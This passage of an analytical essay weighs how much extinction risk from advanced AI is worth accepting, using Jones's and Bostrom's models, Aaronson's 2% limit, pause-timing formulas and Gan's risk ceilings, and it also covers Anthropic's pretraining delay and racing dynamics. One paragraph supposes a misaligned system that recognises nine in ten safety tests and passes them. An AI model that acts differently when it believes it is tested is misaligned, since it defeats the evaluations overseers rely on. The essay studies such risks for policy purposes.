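| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With log utility, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. With *γ* at 2, people should stop using the AI after four and a half years.

The log result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2% a year, the risk from the first year of AI is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the AI adds only 10%, so people should never switch it on. At 0.5% a year, the same formula implies that they should run it for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. A safer AI can therefore lead people to take more risk overall, because they use it for much longer.

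Higher values of *γ* imply that people should accept so little risk because they limit how much money can improve life. In Jones's units, a year of life today is worth 6. With *γ* at 2, it can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become, and with *γ* at 3 the limit is 6.5. People would therefore be risking their lives for an improvement of at most a sixth, even if they became infinitely wealthy.

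Poorer people have more to gain. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a *v* of 2.5 and should accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. The limit is about 1.7% for an average American and 0.8% for someone who consumes twice the average. These limits assume that the poorer person's income grows by 10% a year, which would depend on who owned the AI.

### Why longer lives raise the limit

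Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch. Without AI, income grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, income either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

| *γ* | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income, same death rate | Infinite income, half the death rate |
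|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At *γ* = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite income raises the limit by only about two points, whereas halving the death rate raises it by 24. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units." A person who dies of heart disease loses the same thing as a person killed by AI, so a lower risk of one can directly offset a higher risk of the other. Extra income adds less and less to people's well-being as they get richer.

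Jones's calculation includes people who will be born later. The table also applies to a planner who counts only people alive today and values each future year 1% less than the one before, because the formula is the same.

If the planner counts future people and hardly discounts at all, the limit drops towards zero when AI doesn't lower the death rate, as a longtermist would expect. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90%, because the birth rate stays fixed in the model and lower mortality therefore makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also tries a version in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population, and the limit is 50%. Both high limits depend on there being room for the extra people. If land or energy caps the population, longer lives mean fewer births and the total number of years lived stays the same,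 so a longtermist has no such reason to accept the risk.

Jones doesn't offer this as an answer to whether society should shut AI down. He points out that he has left out spending on safety, and that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with length of life, leaving income aside. In his simplest model, people can launch superintelligence immediately or never. If they never launch it, they have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. If they launch it and it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy is then around 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies immediately.

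Let *x* be the probability that everyone dies. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This is the break-even rule again, with *B* equal to the 1,360 years gained and *L* equal to the 40 years lost. At a risk of exactly 97%, life expectancy is 42 years, two years more than without AI. But nobody would live for 42 years on those terms. They would have a 97% chance of dying immediately and a 3% chance of living for many centuries.

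The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

| Years left after a successful launch | Limit if life is as good as now | Limit if life is twice as good |
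|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 44 | 9% | 55% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% |

So if AI adds 20 years to the average person's life and does nothing else, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. The bottom row shows that a large enough improvement in quality of life can justify a high risk even if nobody lives any longer.

These limits give a year in the distant future the same weight as next year. If people discount future years at 3%, the middle of the three rates Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the 97% falls to 44%, because most of the extra centuries are so far away that they get little weight.

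Most of the disagreement between the two models comes from how far AI is assumed to extend life. Jones assumes it would double life expectancy, while Bostrom assumes it would multiply it by 35. Putting Bostrom's death rates into Jones's second model, with *γ* at 2 and 10% growth, raises the highest acceptable risk from 29% to about 72%.

### How much people want the extra centuries

Bostrom recognises that a ten-year extension may matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. To allow for this, he uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. This lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 93% for 1,400 years of remaining life, and from 33% to 26% for 60 years.

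This hardly changes the answer, but the curve may be a poor guide to such long lives. It comes from studies of how people value length of life, and presumably none of the participants were choosing between 40 years and 1,400. It also implies that a person would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining years. Bostrom expects few people to accept such a gamble with a 50% chance of death, and many would surely refuse it at 10%.

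The next table keeps the same kind of curve but changes how steeply it flattens.

| Highest risk of immediate death accepted to double one's remaining years | Highest risk accepted to go from 40 years to 1,400 |
|---|---|
| 50% (every year counts equally) | 97% |
| 40% (Bostrom's curve) | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

Someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of death to double their remaining years should therefore reject any AI with an extinction risk above 5%, even if success meant living to 1,400. This preference is rational and means only that most of what they want from life fits into the next few decades.

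Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks ordinary people would be at the cautious end. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and would think you were crazy for asking. He gives no survey to support this, and first reactions to such a strange question may be weak evidence. People do accept dangerous operations when they would otherwise die soon.

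Bostrom says that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal than like Russian roulette. The comparison suits somebody with advanced heart disease and months to live. A healthy 30-year-old will also die of aging, but not for another 50 years or so, and few surgeons would offer her an operation with a 30% death rate to treat it.

### If the extra years don't come

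Suppose a well-behaved superintelligence has only a 10% chance of finding out how to stop ageing, and otherwise leaves life expectancy unchanged. Success is then worth 176 years of life on average, and the limit on acceptable risk is still 77%. If the chance is 1%, the limit falls to 25%.

A stronger objection to the model is that people might be able to live longer without superintelligence. Suppose specialised medical tools would deliver the same 1,400-year lives ten years later, with no risk of extinction. Even at Bostrom's high death rate of 2.5% a year, 78% of people would live to benefit, and the highest risk worth accepting to launch now would fall from 97% to about 21%. If the tools had only an even chance of working, the limit would be 59%. The same reasoning applies to AI that only gives advice, because people have reason to accept the risk of delegation only for the extra years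 of life it would add.

The model also has just two outcomes, long life and immediate death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and concludes that people could tolerate an even higher risk of misalignment than of extinction, perhaps as high as 100%. That is reasonable if the survivors would have decent lives, but an AI able to keep people healthy for 1,400 years could also keep them miserable for that long. If such a life is as bad as the long, healthy one is good, each percentage point of risk of the miserable outcome offsets one percentage point of the chance of the good one. Launching would then raise expected well-being only if the good outcome were at least three percentage points more likely than the miserable one.

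### When the average hides most of the deaths

Bostrom's formula uses only the average, so it gives the same result for a 10% chance of ending ageing for everyone as for a treatment that ends ageing for 10% of people. The average is 176 years and the limit is 77% in both cases, but in the second, nine people in ten would face a 77% risk of death with no benefit.

In a footnote, he says that *x* could more generally be the fraction of the population expected to die. So the model gives the same score to two plans. One has a 97% chance of killing everybody. The other is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and gives the remaining 246 million about 1,400 years each. Nearly everyone would regard the second plan as an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the first is worse, since the second leaves survivors who could have children.

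Jones acknowledges the same feature in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. He says many people feel that the two are different, and accounting for this difference could lead to more cautious limits.

In reply to readers who raised this problem, Bostrom says his model was meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that a lottery creates a large inequality between winners and losers, which extinction would not.

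The plans do differ on equality, but that seems a weak reason to prefer the one that might leave nobody alive. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is less convincing, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 50% chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology advance. Whether it may impose that risk on people who haven't agreed is a question about rights, which calculating average lifespans can't answer.

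### Caring about what happens to everyone else

People alive today can have an interest in what happens after they die, and a person-affecting view can count that interest. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or want their language, religion or science to continue. Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation is almost entirely about people's own well-being, and says it leaves out his own concern for future generations.

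The objection can go into the formula. Suppose humanity's survival is worth as much to someone as *h* extra years of her own life. She loses that as well if everyone dies, so the gamble for 1,400 years is worthwhile only if

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *h*)

| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Limit if success means 1,400 years | Limit if success means 60 years |
|---|---|---|
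| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 40 | 94% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 0.2% |

The second row describes someone who would give up the rest of her life to ensure humanity's survival. Her limit for 1,400 years is still 94%, because the formula assumes that those years are worth 35 times as much to her as the life she has now. If she would also risk no more than 10% to double her remaining years, her limit falls to about 26%. Concern for humanity therefore makes the biggest difference to people who don't place an enormous value on living for centuries, or who don't expect AI to make that possible.

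Bostrom discusses concern for others mainly as it affects timing. A grandmother who would gain from an early launch might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while young people might want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. That is plausible for relatives who are already alive, but no opposing preference cancels a wish for humanity to continue. He accepts that people can have such wishes, though he has pointed out to critics that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on protecting distant generations. That suggests *h* is smaller than people like to think, but it doesn't show that *h* is close to zero, because voters who neglect distant generations might still be horrified by a plan that could prevent those generations from existing.

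### Who gains most from haste

The average of 40 remaining years covers people in very different situations, so a risk worth accepting for some would be far too high for others. If a successful launch would give everyone 20 more years, an 80-year-old with eight years left would have reason to accept a risk of up to 71%, but a ten-year-old with 70 years left would have reason to accept no more than 22%. Seriously ill people are in much the same position as the 80-year-old.

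Bostrom argues that fairness might favour the old, and therefore launching sooner. On a prioritarian view, helping people counts for more the worse off they are, and people who are about to die seem worse off than people with decades ahead of them. The poor also tend to have fewer years left than the rich, and less to lose if things go wrong.

Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view, which holds that an 80-year-old has already had a full life and that the child has the stronger claim to reach 70. He argues that old age is often lonely and painful now, but need not be if medicine could restore people's health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they still valued the time they had.

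The study is good evidence against the full cup view, but it also weakens part of Bostrom's case. If a patient would trade no more than one month in twelve for excellent health, then excellent health makes her life at most about 9% better. Putting that into the formula, with no increase in lifespan, gives a limit of about 8% on the risk she would have reason to accept. For those patients, better health alone wouldn't justify a large risk, so the case would have to depend on longer life or on improvements other than health.

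Longer life might also come too late for the oldest people. In the model, the death rate falls on the day of launch, but real treatments would need testing and delivery. If that took ten years, most 85-year-olds would share the risk of extinction but die before they benefited.

### What Bostrom does and doesn't claim

Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of existing people, and leaves the impersonal view for future work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." He has since told readers that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth about ethics, and sees it as one of several views represented in a "moral parliament."

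The choice between now and never is also only his starting point. Most of the paper is about when to launch, and in its models, a short pause is often best once the technology exists. A person could accept the 97% limit and still think it foolish to launch at a 20% risk if a year's work would reduce the risk to 10%.

Häggström is unimpressed by the disclaimers. He accuses Bostrom of using a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the other analysis, and he worries about the effect on people who run AI companies. He also complains that the paper doesn't mention consent.

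It is normal and useful for philosophers to work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and Bostrom spent years doing this for the impersonal view. Häggström's criticism of the presentation is stronger. The abstract says that the paper takes a person-affecting stance, but its opening line about risky surgery doesn't state this condition, and neither does the same comparison in the conclusion. A busy executive could easily remember the surgery comparison and the 97% figure but forget what they depend on.

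### The Faust parameter

Some people name a limit without modelling it, as Scott Aaronson did with his Faust parameter of 2%. He first gave the figure in a blog post in early 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI. In his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he described the parameter as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions," and said his might be as high as 0.02. The benefit he originally weighed against the risk was therefore knowledge, not wealth or longer life.

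Some readers took the 2% as his estimate of the danger. He replied that he had never said so, and then gave an estimate that was also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing with "extreme caution." The first figure is a limit on acceptable risk, and the second is an estimate of the actual risk. Someone whose limit is 2% but who believes the risk is 20% should want AI development to stop.

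Aaronson's 2% limit is close to what Jones's second model gives at *γ* = 3 when AI doesn't lengthen lives, and far below every value in Bostrom's table except those for cases where AI adds little or nothing to life. Aaronson doesn't derive the limit from a calculation, so readers can't tell how it should change if the benefits turned out larger or smaller.

The number of times people take such a risk also matters, as in Häggström's warning about repeated releases. If each of 35 new models carries an independent 2% risk, humanity has less than an even chance of surviving them all. Keeping the total risk to 2% would mean allowing each release only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700, and the companies would have to agree on how to divide that 2% among themselves.

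Even a person who thinks a 2% risk of death is well worth taking for the first launch has less reason to take it again. Before any launch, that risk shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about ten months. After a successful launch that gives her 1,400 years, the same risk shortens it by 28 years, so the next model would have to add at least that much to her life to be worth launching.

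## Whether waiting makes delegation safer

Time alone doesn't make an AI safer. If a company shelves a model for a year and nobody studies it, the model is just as dangerous a year later, and people it might have saved have died. Delay is worthwhile only if researchers use it to lower the risk, by learning to build better-motivated systems, or to reveal it, by learning to tell good systems from bad ones. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls these two abilities safety progress and risk evaluation. He adds a third, capability restraint, which is the ability to hold back development while the other two catch up.

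Extra time may have become useful only recently. People have called for a pause since 2023, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks they had no good answer then for how to use the extra time. The models of the day couldn't deceive or manipulate anyone to much effect, so he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk," but he doesn't say by how much. That depends on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured it.

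### How long people alive today should wait

Bostrom's timing model treats the launch of superintelligence as a single act of very broad delegation. Let *p*₀ be the probability that launching today would kill everyone. Safety research shrinks that probability at a constant yearly rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. If the launch happens after *t* years, a person alive today can expect to live for another

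(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

years. The first part is her life before the launch. The second is her life afterwards, which she gets only if she lives to see the launch and survives it. Waiting makes the launch safer but gives her more time to die beforehand. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), so the best wait is

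*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the answer is negative, she should want the launch immediately.

Bostrom's 97% limit is based on 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so *m*₀ is 0.025 and *m*₁ is about 0.0007. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The balance point is then 0.0243 divided by 0.1304, which is 18.6%. She waits about 0.7 years for the risk to fall to that level if it starts at 20%, and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In both cases she then accepts an 18.6% chance of death.

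The same formula gives very different answers at other rates of progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Wait from a 20% start | Wait from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

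Bostrom points out that very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour launching early. If progress is fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. If it is slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. So people with no hope for safety research and people with great faith in it could both oppose a ten-year pause.

The 0.7-year wait is based on the model's 2.5% death rate. With the real rate of about 0.76%, the balance point falls to about 6%, and the wait when starting at 20% grows to about 11 years. The true wait is probably a little shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Bostrom's conclusion that people should often launch quickly therefore depends heavily on a simplification he makes for convenience.

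If people discount the future, valuing each year 3% less than the one before, the original 0.7-year wait becomes 2.6 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch at once, because the same impatience makes them want the better life sooner.

### How long to wait for humanity's sake

A longtermist, who thinks a few years' delay wastes almost none of the future, has a different reason to stop waiting. The only deaths that matter much to her calculation are everyone's at once, so she compares the danger from AI with the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. Bostrom credits Binder with a minimal model of this choice, from 2021. If *δ* is the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes, the probability that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

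e^(−*δt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))

This is highest when the risk from AI has fallen to *δ* / (*δ* + *r*).

If the starting risk is still 20% and falls by 10% a year, and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the launch should wait until the risk is 0.001 divided by 0.106, or about 0.94%. Getting there from 20% takes ln(0.2 / 0.0094) / 0.105, or about 29 years. The two kinds of evaluation therefore give launch dates 28 years apart, even though they use the same facts about the AI.

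| Wait | Risk at launch | Expected further years for a person alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 | 80% |
| 0.7 years | 18.6% | 1,121 | 81% |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 1,094 | 88% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 1,023 | 92% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 692 | 96% |

The third column uses Bostrom's high death rate, under which about half of people now alive would die during a 29-year wait. Even so, waiting five years shortens the average person's expected lifespan by only about 2% compared with the best date for her, and it raises humanity's chance of survival from 81% to 88%. Someone who cares about both lifespan and humanity's survival therefore has good reason to wait years longer than 0.7, though not necessarily 29.

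The 29-year figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. With a background hazard of 1% a year, the best wait is about eight years. The calculation also assumes that researchers can keep cutting the risk by 10% a year for three decades. If they ran out of ideas after ten years, the risk would stay at 7%, and further waiting would only expose humanity to other dangers.

### Pausing once the system exists

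Researchers probably learn faster when they can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom divides the wait into the period before anyone has built AGI and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects moderate safety progress in the first period, because researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can probe it in a restricted setting and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, then several years at about the pre-AGI pace, and finally a very slow phase.

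Suppose a finished system starts with a 20% risk. Researchers cut the remaining risk by 10% a month for four months, then by 30% over the next year, and by 5% a year after that. The risk is 13% after four months and 9% after 16. Once progress slows to 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 32%, according to the earlier table, so people should launch after 16 months. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause is similarly short, from a few months to a few years.

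If time with the finished system is so productive, it can make sense to build it quickly and then pause before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one of his examples, AGI would ordinarily take five years, but the best plan speeds up development enough to launch after 1.3 years.

This advice is risky for anyone who can't be sure the pause will happen. A company that races to AGI will have rivals close behind and investors waiting, so stopping will be hardest in the months when a pause would be most productive. Building a model is also hard to separate from deploying it. If the AI company in the opening example puts its new model in charge of research "to accelerate safety work," it has already delegated broadly, even if no customer has used the model, so such a pause protects people only if it restricts the developer's own use.

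Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. The best policy then depends on the results, such as launching after several passes and continuing to work after failures.

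Leaving aside any safety work done in the meantime, passing a single test lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing it raises the average to about 80%. The people in charge can therefore launch early when the system is probably safe and hold back when it isn't, which they couldn't do if they fixed the launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if they are willing and able to act on the results.

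The weak point is the assumption that dangerous systems usually fail tests. Suppose the risk is the chance that the system is misaligned, and a misaligned system recognises nine in ten tests as tests and passes those. One pass then lowers the average risk only from 50% to 48%. A developer who still assumed that dangerous systems usually fail would launch after a few passes, with far too much confidence. A fixed delay could then be safer than a policy that responds to test results.

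*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a related criticism of rules that let a company continue until outside auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may work less well than expected. He also thinks nobody currently knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would then have to make judgments without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to approve. This is a good reason to start slowing down before a test fails, but a rule for doing so still has to specify what evidence would end the delay.

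### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for progress

Regulators would have to write rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what they could honestly promise. They could promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a cap. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has proposed such a cap for each leading company, giving 1% a month as an example. Outside assessors would judge the risk.

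Under a cap of 1% a month on the risk of causing a catastrophe, a company that stayed at the limit would have about an 11% chance of causing one within a year. If three companies stayed at the limit, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe that year would be about 30%. The cap keeps the total risk low only if the companies spend most of their time well below it.

The other promise is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan sets this limit because, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, the leading companies could stand still for roughly a year before a rival drew level.

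Gan distinguishes the risk of operating a model, which has new opportunities to cause harm every month it is in use, from the risk of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Slowing down doesn't reduce the risk of each advance, and it adds months of operation at every level along the way. A slowdown during which nobody learns anything therefore makes catastrophe more likely. Safety research makes delay worthwhile, because each lesson lowers both kinds of risk from then on.

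In Gan's main scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all intellectual work. The chance of an irreversible loss of control in that time is 75%, and about three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The ceiling on the hazard is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, just operating the final model would create a hazard about 57 times the three companies' combined ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times to reach that ceiling.

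At Gan's central estimate of safety productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research. The whole job takes 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30 (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research is a fraction *a* as productive as that estimate, the job takes 17.2/*a* months. The company can meet both promises only if

17.2 / *a* ≤ 30

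which means that *a* must be at least 0.57. If research is only half as productive as Gan supposes, the job takes over 34 months, and no way of scheduling the work can keep both promises. A regulator who can't put a lower bound on safety productivity can guarantee the ceiling or the deadline, but not both.

Even an *a* of 0.57 may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power to build the models. Gan describes a policy that works when *a* is at least 0.69. The company spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path 12 months late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the same development work needs an eighth of the company's total instead of half. The rest goes into more safety research.

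At *a* = 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the policy of this type with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of preparation, and customers lose 4.1%.

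These inputs are judgments, mostly from the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 75% and the estimate that strict safety rules would reduce it to 40%. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a one-year pause and works out from this how productive safety research must be. The model therefore assumes that a year of research would make AI much safer, and can't be used as evidence that it would. Gan notes that other estimates of the danger are far lower, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules and that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts.

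The reasoning about promises is more likely to hold up than the numbers. What people do during a pause also matters. In Gan's scenario, a company that stops capability research and gives all its computing power to customers learns less than a quarter as much about safety each month as it would if it moved the freed computing power into safety research.

Companies can also reduce the risk without delaying any new capability. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers taking the extra computing power for safety from customers and leaving capability research alone. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. A company that says it can't wait could still do this.

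### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability teams to projects that include alignment.

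In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's postponement of one training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continued, including most of the work that leads to stronger models.

The pause delays capabilities by two or three days, but it could improve safety by more than that suggests. Six weeks of security work before a powerful model exists might prevent a theft, and the staff who changed jobs may stay in safety research long after January. A three-day delay would lead to at most about 510,000 deaths, assuming earlier AI would have prevented every death, so even a cut in extinction risk of one in 16,000 would make up for them. But nobody outside Anthropic can check what it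 learned. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. This wait applies to the kind of delegation that could speed up development most. Amodei wants a law that would require waits of 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of such waits. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The delays are this short because researchers carry on with the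 previous model, which is only slightly worse.

By these estimates, neither rule would provide the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 is more accurate, and believes the driver should stop.

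Stronger limits would provide more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capability research at 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the period of fastest AI progress by about a year. They think even this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable. The same group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

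### If others go ahead anyway

The usual objection to waiting is that somebody else will build the system first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping or pausing AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Such leads are long enough for the pauses in many of Bostrom's scenarios, but far too short for a wait of 9.4 or 29 years.

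The objection depends on how dangerous the rival is as well as on whether it will go ahead. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates Anthropic's position with an 80% chance that things go right if the company builds the technology and 60% if someone else does. Suppose waiting a year would cut the company's own risk from 20% to 10%, but a rival with a 40% risk might launch first, with probability *π*. Waiting lowers the overall risk if

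0.4*π* + 0.1(1 − *π*) < 0.2

which holds when *π* is below one in three. If the rival is no more dangerous than the company is today, with a risk of 20%, waiting lowers the overall risk unless the rival is certain to launch first. Even then it makes no difference to the risk. So "they will do it anyway" is a reason to hurry only for a company that is safer than its rivals. Any company can believe this about itself, but they can't all be right.

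Rivals' progress also depends partly on the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. Competitors may also welcome a joint slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first proposal. But a favourable response doesn't commit them to slowing down, and Karpf points out that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race.

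Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so doing it will probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research at once to buy time and show China that America is serious, then resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small. He also wants coordination with China, but Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown in America alone is probably enough. They disagree largely about how quickly safety research can reduce the risk. If a year or two of research would solve the problem, America's existing lead might provide nearly enough time.

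A long pause could also go wrong. Bostrom worries that it could push development into secret military programmes, require oppressive enforcement, or turn into a permanent ban. If computing power kept growing during the pause, progress could be explosive once it ended. Gan proposes spending the extra computing power on safety research and holding development to its old pace. Whether the growth helps or harms therefore depends on whether any rule remains in force after the pause. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent halt baffling. She compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She is probably right that people wouldn't forget a technology this valuable, but an enforcement agency with an interest in its own survival could still keep a ban going for a long time.

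#### When a mutual halt serves both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to challenge the common assumption that a halt can't last because each country would gain by breaking it. In its model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country and, if the winner takes all, losing safely is worth 0. In a catastrophe, each country loses *C*, which can be far more than the value of winning. A country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses puts safety first and can still win without that danger.

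Take two equally capable countries, under the paper's assumption of low uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A country that breaks the agreement raises its chance of winning to 82%, so its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. Breaking the agreement is then a mistake even for a completely selfish country, provided the other side keeps to it. Compared with winning safely, defeat is worse for a country by 1 and catastrophe by 1 + *C*, so a government that thinks human extinction is at least three times as bad as its country's defeat has a *C* of at least 2, which is above the threshold.

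Keeping to the agreement still requires trust. When *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each country should pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. A country should pause regardless of what its rival does only when *C* is above 8.9. Inspections and other compliance checks matter most in the middle range, where two governments that both want a halt could still race because neither trusts the other to pause.

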